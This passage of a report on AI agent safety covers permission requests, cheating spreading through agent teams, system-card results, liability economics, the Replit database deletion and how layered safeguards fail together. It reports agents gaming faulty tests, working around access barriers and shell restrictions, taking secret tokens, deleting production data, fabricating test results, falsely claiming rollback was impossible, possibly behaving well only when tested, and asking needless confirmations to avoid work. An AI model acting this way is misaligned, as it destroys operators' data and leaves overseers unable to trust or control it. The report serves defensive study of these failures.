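An agent's request for permission is of little use if nobody answers it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran GPT-6 Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises. The model often (81%) tried to ask the user for permission before certain actions, but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. A scaffold could prevent this by holding the action until a person replies.

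Developers also have reason to discourage questions. OpenAI treats unnecessary requests for confirmation as a form of misbehaviour and tests for them, since an agent can use them to avoid work. The finance manager who faced fifty approvals a week would probably also want fewer unnecessary requests. Training therefore has to teach the model when a question is worth the interruption, which is harder than teaching it to ask more or less often.

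### Teams in which no agent checks the whole

An agent in a team can fail in the opposite way, by keeping so strictly to its own task that nobody checks the overall result. If one agent at the building firm read the invoices, another looked up suppliers and a third sent payments, each could follow its instructions without any of them checking that the payee matched the invoice.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. All agents in a team used the same model. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, typically with about 30 runs of each model in each arrangement.

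In one task the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. The average cost would then be at least (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445, so the agents could not meet both goals and had to choose between them.

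The teams' programs missed more sepsis patients than the single agents' programs did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. They had another model read the records of each run and note whether any agent tested the finished program, discovered harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams. When the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points, so the behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

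That figure warrants some caution. The model that read the records had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgements even though it had to support them with quotations. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. All five models also came from one company.

Changing the teams gives more direct evidence. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system, and one coding agent became safety lead, with authority to change any file. Together, these measures brought the teams close to single-agent results in most cases. Having agents review one another's work or talk in a group chat did not help reliably, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

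### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that share their work can also pick up shortcuts from one another. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of them using GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family. He preregistered the experiments, fixing the methods and predictions in writing beforehand. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain if they could not finish. An agent that made the faulty test pass anyway counted as cheating.

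Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When he gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When he removed it from the instructions of team agents with an empty record, 4 of 68 cheated.

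Seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" had a much larger effect, and 94% of agents shown one went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those shown only honest work. A rejected cheat still contained a working method for passing the test, and rejecting it gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the code also cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents gave warnings, the final share of cheaters was held to 12%. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record showed no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82%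 if it showed that the system had already accepted it.

The agents were not trained during these experiments, so they responded only to the text the scaffold gave them. The design of a shared record therefore affects safety. Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then.

The results may not apply to other work, since every task was a programming problem with one faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The habit was also fairly fragile. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%), but the difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

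### Will better models remove the problem?

One model in Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5, resisted completely and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the experiment.

OpenAI also reports large improvements. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. The detailed results in the OpenAI system card mostly support this:

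| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Worked around a barrier such as "access denied" | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get round a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome at work, without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome at work, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Took a seriously objectionable action in a replayed coding session | 0.135% | 0.063% |

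Critics doubt that the tests measure ordinary behaviour. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that GPT-6 Astra may be faking good behaviour. It questions a test in which models had to solve very hard hacking problems, like those in the Hugging Face break-in, while an easier but forbidden target was available. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none.

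There is some reason to suspect that GPT-6 Astra behaved better because it thought it might be in a test. In the replayed coding sessions, it mentioned this possibility in its reasoning in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every session in which either model did so, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This answers part of the objection, but the models may also have suspected a test without writing it down. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested GPT-6 Astra for deception, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

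Progress has also been uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol was worse than its predecessor at staying within users' intentions. The most capable model in the sepsis study had the largest gap between teams and single agents. GPT-6 Astra received more flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials, the behaviour that preceded the PocketOS deletion. In one replayed session, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and the model took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

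Even a real and lasting fall in the incident rate doesn't guarantee fewer incidents, because their number also depends on how much people use agents. In 54,218 replayed sessions, OpenAI's monitor flagged 73 serious actions by GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 by GPT-6 Astra. At those rates, a million sessions would produce about 1,350 flags for Sol and 630 for Astra, so growth in use to about 2.15 times its earlier level would cancel out the improvement. Longer jobs also raise the number, because an agent can go wrong at any turn. The measured rates don't capture this effect, since OpenAI replayed only the last turn of each session.

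An agent's access and the safeguards around it determine whether a flagged action does harm, but someone still has to review the flags. AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that an earlier OpenAI monitor reviewed tens of millions of internal coding sessions in about five months. At most one session in 10,000 raised a moderate alert, and many of these alerts came from deliberate tests, but people still had about 1,000 conversations to review.

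## How do the incentives of developers, platforms and users raise the risk?

Narrower tools and pauses for approval make an agent safer, but they also make it slower or more expensive to run. Whether a company uses them depends partly on who bears the delay or expense and who is harmed without these safeguards. The company that could most easily prevent a loss would often bear only a small part of it.

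### What each party gains and loses

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on someone who had no part in the decision that caused it. For example, the PocketOS deletion disrupted car rental firms that had not chosen the coding agent, the access token or the backup arrangement. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear part of the loss. An operator who assumes the cloud host keeps backups has less reason to worry about what an agent might delete.

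The table lists what each party probably gains from autonomy and loses in an incident. The entries are inferences from how each party earns money, because companies rarely publish their reasons for a default setting.

| Party | Gain from more autonomy and fewer interruptions | Loss it bears | Loss it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model finishes longer tasks, so people use it more | Reputation, some customers | Operators' data and money |
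| Agent product maker | Users get started quickly and see fewer prompts | Reputation, some customers | Operators' data and money |
| Platform | Agents bring more activity and need less support | Recovery work, some customers | Operators' lost time and data |
| Operator | Staff spend less time on the task | Its own data, money and customers | Disruption to its customers and suppliers |

The operator usually has the most to lose of the four, but it knows the least about how the model behaves or what the platform's keys allow. Anthropic and Cursor had no data of their own in the storage volume that PocketOS lost.

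OpenAI said it dropped its instructions against overwriting users' work because it wanted to give GPT-5.6 more independence. Railway's easiest route to a token may have given such broad access because the company wanted to keep setup short for new users, but this is a guess, since Abdelwahab did not give a reason.

### A worthwhile precaution that nobody buys

Suppose a new check would compare the payee on every invoice, order and payment, and hold any payment where they differ. It would cost £30,000 a year and prevent £100,000 of expected harm. Expected harm is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of losing £1 million counts as £100,000. Without the check, the agent product maker, the bank and the building firm would each bear £20,000 of that harm, and suppliers and other outsiders would bear the remaining £40,000.

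The check is worth having because it saves £70,000 more than it costs. Yet none of the three will buy it alone, because each would pay £30,000 to save £20,000. If they share the cost equally, each pays £10,000 and comes out £10,000 ahead.

Even then, each would prefer the other two to pay. If two of them split the cost, each would pay £15,000 and still gain £5,000, while the third would save £20,000 without paying anything. All three therefore have a reason to hold out, and a deal is worthwhile only if negotiating it costs less than the £30,000 they stand to gain together.

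If outsiders bear £80,000 of the harm, the three parties together save only £20,000, so no way of sharing the £30,000 cost makes the check worthwhile for all three. The table shows how the result changes with the outsiders' share of the harm, assuming the three parties split the rest equally.

| Harm to outsiders | Harm to the three parties | Gain to one party that buys the check alone | Joint gain if all three share the cost |
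|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £100,000 | £3,333 | £70,000 |
| £40,000 | £60,000 | −£10,000 | £30,000 |
| £70,000 | £30,000 | −£20,000 | £0 |
| £80,000 | £20,000 | −£23,333 | −£10,000 |

A contract between the three companies is enough if outsiders bear £40,000, but if outsiders bear £80,000, someone has to make the companies answer for harm to others, for instance through legal liability. The suppliers could pay for the check themselves, since it would save them far more than it costs, but they are scattered, and many may not know that their customer uses an agent.

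### When nobody can tell who was careless

An agreement to share the cost also depends on whether each party can see that the others have done their part, and often they can't. A model developer could cut back on testing, or a host could put off a fix, and the others would see only whether incidents happened. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied this problem in a group whose joint output is visible but whose individual efforts are not. If the members divide the whole output among themselves, some will do too little.

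Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof. Let *x* be the value of the group's output and *s*ᵢ(*x*) the pay of member *i*, with all the pay adding up to *x*. The group does best when each member works until one more hour adds only as much output as the hour costs that member in effort. Members will work that long only if they receive the whole value of what the last hour adds. So each member's pay must rise by £1 whenever output rises by £1:

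*s*₁′(*x*) = *s*₂′(*x*) = … = *s*ₙ′(*x*) = 1

But the pay adds up to the output, so when output rises by £1, everyone's pay together can rise by only £1:

*s*₁′(*x*) + *s*₂′(*x*) + … + *s*ₙ′(*x*) = 1

Both equations can hold only if the group has a single member. Border calls this short argument a "fake proof" because it assumes that pay changes smoothly with output. His longer proof also covers sudden jumps in pay, such as bonuses.

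The same problem arises when companies share losses. Suppose each of three companies could take a separate precaution that costs £40,000 and prevents £100,000 of expected harm, and the three split every loss equally. Each precaution would save the company paying for it only £33,333, so none of them would take it. They would act if each lost more than £40,000 for every £100,000 of harm, but the three would then pay more than £120,000 in total, and the excess would have to go to someone outside the group.

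In Border's example of a scheme that works, each member gets a fixed bonus if output reaches the best level and nothing if it falls short, so the members never receive everything they produce. Holmstrom concludes that this creates a role for a principal, someone outside the team who runs such a scheme. He suggests that this gives firms whose owners and workers are partly separate an advantage over partnerships. The companies behind an AI agent usually have no common owner, so they are more like a partnership.

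How well the theory fits depends on how much effort is hidden. Anyone could read Railway's warning about backups, for example, but outsiders still don't know whether Cursor asked anyone to approve the deletion. Good records of what each component did would reduce Holmstrom's problem, because each company could then lose money only for its own carelessness.

### Parties that cannot pay for the harm

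Liability does little to deter carelessness by a company that has too little money to pay for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986) analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with assets of $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as if it cost only $30,000, because that is the most anyone can collect. They will therefore take too little care and engage in risky activities too often.

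Suppose a small firm with £30,000 runs an agent that has a 10% chance each year of causing other people £100,000 of harm. The firm could halve that chance by spending £2,500. This would prevent £5,000 of expected harm, but it would save the firm only £1,500 (5% of the £30,000 it could lose), so the firm doesn't do it. If the agent earns the firm £4,000 a year, the firm will also keep running it, because it expects to pay only £3,000 a year in compensation, even though the expected harm is £10,000.

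The firm would take the precaution if doing so freed it from all liability, since it would then avoid the whole £3,000. Shavell therefore finds the problem less severe where the law holds people liable only for negligence. His model describes individuals, as does the one in his later paper (Shavell, 2005), where he expected many of the conclusions, though not all, to apply to firms.

Backups are a special case because they reduce the harm from an accident without making it less likely. If a backup would cut the harm to others from £100,000 to £40,000, a firm with only £30,000 would lose everything either way, so it would save nothing by keeping one unless it also needed the data. Economists have found conditions under which people who cannot pay for all the harm they cause take too much care, but *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this can never happen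 with precautions that only reduce the size of the harm.

Insurance can help, but Shavell shows why poorer parties tend to avoid it. If someone with $30,000 bought full cover for a $100,000 loss, 70% of the premium would pay for losses they would not otherwise have to bear.

People who buy cover will take the right amount of care if the insurer can observe how careful they are and set premiums to match. Otherwise, cover makes them less careful, which is the moral hazard described earlier. In Shavell's model, people who must buy full cover from an insurer that cannot observe their behaviour take no care at all. The Soviet Union prohibited liability insurance, apparently because it feared that insurance would weaken deterrence.

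An insurer could easily check whether the building firm's bank key has a spending limit, but would find it much harder to check whether the finance manager reads each payment before approving it. Insurance is therefore likely to encourage limits and backups more than attentive supervision. It also works better where the operator keeps unalterable records, as Leung and colleagues recommend.

### How an organisation drifts towards an accident

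In the models so far, each party weighs the advantages and disadvantages of its choices. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial safety at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, described how an organisation can become unsafe without anyone making that calculation.

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes daily work as moving within a space with three boundaries, beyond which the company goes bankrupt, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work becomes unsafe. Managers push the work away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and staff push it away from overload by finding easier methods. Both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary. This can happen without anyone planning it, because people constantly vary how they work and keep the variations that save time or money.

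Extra safeguards can hide movement toward the boundary. When several defences protect against the same accident, weakening one usually has no visible effect, so the people who weakened it get no warning. How close one person is to the boundary depends on what people in other departments have done to the remaining defences.

Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and docking procedure all contributed. People in separate parts of the business made these decisions while trying to work efficiently, and none could easily see the combined effect. Rasmussen therefore rejects the idea that such accidents come from independent failures that happen to coincide.

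At the building firm, for example, the finance manager saved time as soon as she switched off the approval step, but no one noticed the lost protection until the wrong payment went out.

Rasmussen doubts that wider safety margins solve the problem, because people adapt and use up the margin. Safety campaigns can counter this, but only while they continue. He prefers to show people where the boundary is. At the building firm, for instance, the agent could have reported each wrong payment the approval step stopped, about one a month.

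Investigators can find drift in the history of almost any accident, and Reason's critics made the same point about latent conditions. A fairer test would be to follow an organisation under pressure before anything has gone badly wrong, and measure both its safeguards and its results.

### A company that set out to double its output

The data in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) come close to such a test. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got accepted per month. The paper analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

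The company reached its target in the tenth month. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Output barely changed when the company announced the target, but it rose by about 12% when each developer began using AI and continued to grow with use.

The share of the company's pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, though it should have risen if pressure to produce more simply led to failure. Each developer produced about 1.4 times as many reversals but 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than to open a new feature there.

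The safeguard changed much more than the results did:

| Share of pull requests with | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment as before.

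Rasmussen would expect this pattern, because human review weakened while the company's measure of success only improved. However, the figures would look the same if AI reviewers caught mistakes as well as people do, in which case the company lost nothing. Because reversals miss many defects and incidents, He and colleagues warn that they cannot rule out a loss of quality. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, but the data do not show whether the bugs were old or new.

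Part of the change also looks deliberate. Late in the period, the company began sending some code changes through AI review and automatic approval, apparently to replace one safeguard with another. The study covers one company with unusually generous AI budgets, and its developers chose when to start using the tools.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the code changes that showed no sign of AI use, and this rate hardly varied over time. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with traceable AI use.

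That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors produced it. The review rate for contributors running fleets of agents fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so AI cannot explain the whole difference.

### Separate agents for separate users

Externalities can also arise among agents that serve different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent acting for every user with a team of agents, one per user, that could message one another.

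In one simulation, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers needed their code tested and merged before a deadline. A third placed urgent patients in a clinic's full calendar, where each booking displaced someone else. In the last, groups ordered food or booked trips together. The table shows results for two of Anthropic's models in three of the settings, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

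| Setting | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group bookings, a single agent's final order respected one user's particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as a team's did.

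Some agents with separate users acted selfishly, but these results alone do not prove selfishness. In the computing task, the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 never did this, yet its teams still scored less than half as much as the single agent. Runs in which agents interfered with other users' jobs usually scored higher than runs without interference.

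Most of the other problems came from inaction and poor communication. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. In the group bookings, someone nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read it in only 47–67% of cases.

The remedies also suggest that self-interest was not the main cause. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, well above the single agents' rates. For the group bookings, they reran cases in which Opus 5 teams had failed. When checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73% of these cases succeeded, compared with 46% in a plain rerun.

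Adding a lead agent helped in the computing task, and groups of 4 and 8 whose lead was told to rank jobs by value did better than the single agent. But in the group bookings, allowing only the lead to check out made almost no difference. None of these remedies changed what any agent stood to gain, so the study provides evidence about coordination but little about companies' motives.

### Do reputation, customers and insurers already reward care?

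Defenders of the industry can argue that the models leave out many of the pressures that make companies careful. A developer whose agent deletes a customer's data may lose many other customers, so its loss can be far larger than its share of the damage. Business customers can refuse to buy until they see evidence of security, and insurers can charge careless firms more. Railway's quick fix fits this view, since it followed a public complaint rather than a court order.

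*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It covers what developers had disclosed by the end of 2025 about 30 prominent agents, most of them new or substantially updated in 2024 and 2025. Of the 30 agents, 25 had documented compliance with a security or data standard, and 18 had a programme for reporting vulnerabilities. The large AI companies reported the most on safety, and Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories.

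Of the 240 safety entries, 135 were empty. Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information on outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a system card about the agent itself rather than the model inside it. Developers had published capability scores for nine agents.

Products that let businesses build their own agents had the largest gaps, with about two-thirds of their safety entries empty. Several offered optional safeguards and left customers to set them up. Customers may not know which safeguards their work needs, and the product maker cannot foresee every use.

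An empty entry in the survey by Staufer and colleagues shows only that the researchers found nothing public, which does not prove that the company was careless. The survey used public information and excluded facts about the underlying model, and only four developers sent substantive corrections. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes developers as "withholding evidence" of their safety practices, which implies a deliberate choice that the survey does not establish. Some developers have since disclosed more. OpenAI's 2026 system cards, for example, include tests on replayed coding sessions.

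Even so, the gaps weaken the argument from reputation. Customers can reward careful developers only if they can tell which ones are careful, and for most of these agents they have at most capability scores or a security certificate to judge by. Reputation also protects customers better than outsiders. For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no default practice of telling users or third parties that they were dealing with an AI. A supplier who never learns that an agent misdirected a payment has no reason to blame the agent's developer.

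Large companies report better, perhaps because they have well-known names to protect, as the defender says, or because they have more assets to lose in court, as Shavell's model predicts. The survey cannot separate these motives. The difference matters for small developers, who may care about their reputation but could not pay for a large loss.

Insurers could make up for some of this by demanding unpublished information. They would need more than the usual certificates. HubSpot, whose Breeze product lets businesses build agents, holds several compliance certifications and has commissioned a security test, but it has not published the test's methods or results. An insurer could ask for those and for records of what Breeze agents did when they ran without a person's approval.

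## Why do several safeguards fail in the same incident?

If the building firm's approval step and name check each miss one wrong payment in ten, and they fail for unrelated reasons, both will miss only one in a hundred. But safeguards around an agent often depend on the same person, the same software or the agent itself, so whatever makes one fail can make the others fail too.

### Preventing, detecting and reversing harm

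Safeguards can act before a harmful action takes effect, alert someone once it has happened, or undo it afterwards.

| Purpose | Examples | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Narrow keys, spending limits, approval requests | A block that the agent cannot get round |
| Detect | Logs, alerts, checks of bank statements | Someone who notices in time and has to act |
| Reverse | Undo periods, backups, rollback | A copy that the agent cannot reach |

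The kind of harm determines which of these can help. A backup can restore a deleted file, but nobody can undo the disclosure once an agent has read a password and passed it on. Detection helps little without time to respond. The building firm's monthly check revealed the wrong payment only after most of the money was gone.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Jason Lemkin was building software with the coding agent of Replit, an online development platform. He had declared a code freeze, a period when no changes are allowed. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, the agent deleted a live database during the freeze, despite repeated instructions to make no changes. It also fabricated test results and data.

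The agent also ruled out a rollback, saying it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin reported in an 18 July post, reproduced by LatestLY, that the rollback had worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote publicly two days later that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones. Fortune also reports improvements to the rollback system and a planning-only mode that lets users work with the agent without risking live code. According to Tom's Hardware, Replit also planned to enforce code freezes in future.

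Before these changes, every kind of safeguard relied partly on the agent. The freeze worked only if the agent obeyed it. The test results were only as reliable as the agent that produced them, and Lemkin might never have tried the rollback if he had believed what the agent told him. Separating the databases removes much of this dependence, because an agent with no connection to production cannot delete anything there, whatever it writes or misunderstands.

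### Five recurring weaknesses

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of agents misusing files on people's computers between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe a demonstrated attack or a flaw. The researchers found a cause in the model in 168 reports, in the scaffold in 218, and in the user's review of the agent's actions in 105. These counts total 491, so at least 101 reports had causes in more than one of the three places. The figures depend on what people chose to report, so they are not rates of failure in ordinary use.

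Replit's code freeze and PocketOS's project rules shared a weakness in that they existed only as text. In 56 of the reports, the model did not follow an explicit instruction. Sometimes it ignored the rule, but in 28 cases the scaffold had dropped the rule from the model's input while shortening a long session. A better model would not solve that problem, since no model can follow a rule that is missing from its input. In another 21 reports, the model followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in a web page, a project file or a similar source.

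Agents also tend to inherit all the permissions of the person who starts them. About 42% of the harmful cases reached beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files, personal documents or stored secrets. Most scaffolds restrict their own tools for reading and writing files, but these restrictions don't cover shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), which the agent can also run. In 77 reports, agents used shell commands to get around the restrictions, for instance by printing a file that the reading tool had blocked. Filters that block particular commands have a similar gap, because there are many ways to delete a file and a filter has to recognise each one.

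Approval requests fail when people accept them by habit or switch them off. In 80 reports, users had allowed actions to run without asking for approval. In 31, the request did not make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows everything in that script to run.

An alert has little value if nobody has to act on it, as with the bank's "close match" warning. Agents seldom report problems themselves. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

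Safeguards can be designed to force a response. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting of its coding agent in which a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks actions, replaces most approval requests. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop and a person takes over. The system is weaker where one agent hands work to another. If the classifier finds a problem in the second agent's actions when the results come back, it only attaches a warning for the first agent.

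Finally, a backup can be lost along with the original, as happened at PocketOS. Git, for example, keeps a project's history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete with everything else. It also leaves out files the user has set it to ignore, which are often the sensitive ones. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered the data, 23% ended in total loss and 17% in partial loss.

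### What a high approval rate shows

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. The company's earlier figure was 93%. A high approval rate alone does not prove that few users read the requests. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who reads every request and refuses only the dangerous one approves 99.9% of them, while a user who reads none and approves everything approves 100%. Judging the safeguard requires knowing how many of the dangerous requests users approve.

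The rate also leaves out every action the agent took without asking. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

Anthropic tested how often people refuse a dangerous permission request in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. While the testers did coding work in a prepared environment, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. They refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

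This is good evidence that people become less attentive as requests pile up, but weaker evidence about the exact rate in real work. The testers had no projects of their own to lose, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because users get more work out of an agent that interrupts them less.

Its data from real use show a difference in the same direction. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These data have a different limitation, because people chose their own mode and may have used the two for different kinds of work.

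Independent studies also find that people often approve agents' requests without reading them closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 21% for reading secrets and 36% for using the internet or outside tools. Among developers who carefully checked the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved actions without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read approval requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away.

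Knowing about problems with agents did not seem to make developers review requests more closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests. The answers are self-reported, and the sample does not represent developers in general.

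According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, people may habitually approve an agent's actions because they are tired or under pressure to deliver, rather than because they trust it. A tool that learns from past approvals which actions to allow automatically could therefore count approvals given out of fatigue as consent.

People do object when a decision is easier to understand. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Some of those refusals will be about how to do the work rather than about safety, but they show that users read plans. Asking less often may help too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic that requests for approval fell by 84% when Claude Code could act freely inside a sandbox, an area with limited access to the rest of the computer. This moves the burden from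 the user to whoever configures the sandbox.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

When several safeguards fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, divides that reason into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why the same cause affected several items. If damp air ruins every gas detector in a room, the damp is the root cause and the shared room is the coupling factor.

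Suppose the building firm's approval screen and weekly payment report both copied the payee's name from the supplier record the agent had selected. If the agent chose the wrong record, both would show "Alder Timbers North" beside a matching account number, and neither would look wrong. The agent's wrong choice would be the root cause, and the copied name would be the coupling factor.

The simplest calculation uses the beta-factor model, in which *β* is the share of each safeguard's failures that come from a cause common to all of them. Take three safeguards that each miss 10% of harmful actions. If they fail independently, the probability that all three miss is

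0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now let *β* be 20%. Each safeguard's 10% then divides into 2% from the shared cause, which defeats all three together, and 8% from causes of its own:

0.02 + 0.08³ = 0.0205, or about 2.05%

About two out of 100 harmful attempts succeed, some 20 times the 0.1 expected if the safeguards failed independently. The next table extends the calculation to other numbers of safeguards.

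| Safeguards, each missing 10% | Independent | *β* = 10% | *β* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 2.00% |

With a *β* of 20%, adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind stops almost no additional harmful actions, because the shared cause that makes the other three fail makes it fail too. Halving *β* nearly halves the number of harmful actions that get through.

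The model relies on the strong assumptions that all the safeguards are equally reliable, that a shared cause defeats every one of them (never just two out of three), and that all other failures are independent. It also keeps each safeguard's total failure rate fixed, so a lower *β* automatically means more independent failures. Rausand criticises this because removing a shared cause should reduce the total.

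The 20% value is an illustration, and it is high by industrial standards. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, has a checklist that yields values of 1% to 10% for sensors. Across that range, three safeguards would miss 0.2% to 1.07% of harmful actions, which is 2 to 11 times the rate if they failed independently. The beta-factor model was built for equipment that breaks down, and this report has no comparable standard value for safeguards around AI agents.

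Also, unlike a faulty valve, an agent looks for another way when something blocks it. The 100 attempts might therefore all come from one agent in one afternoon, and if it learns from each refusal, its later attempts may be more likely to succeed than its first.

### Evidence that safeguards share causes

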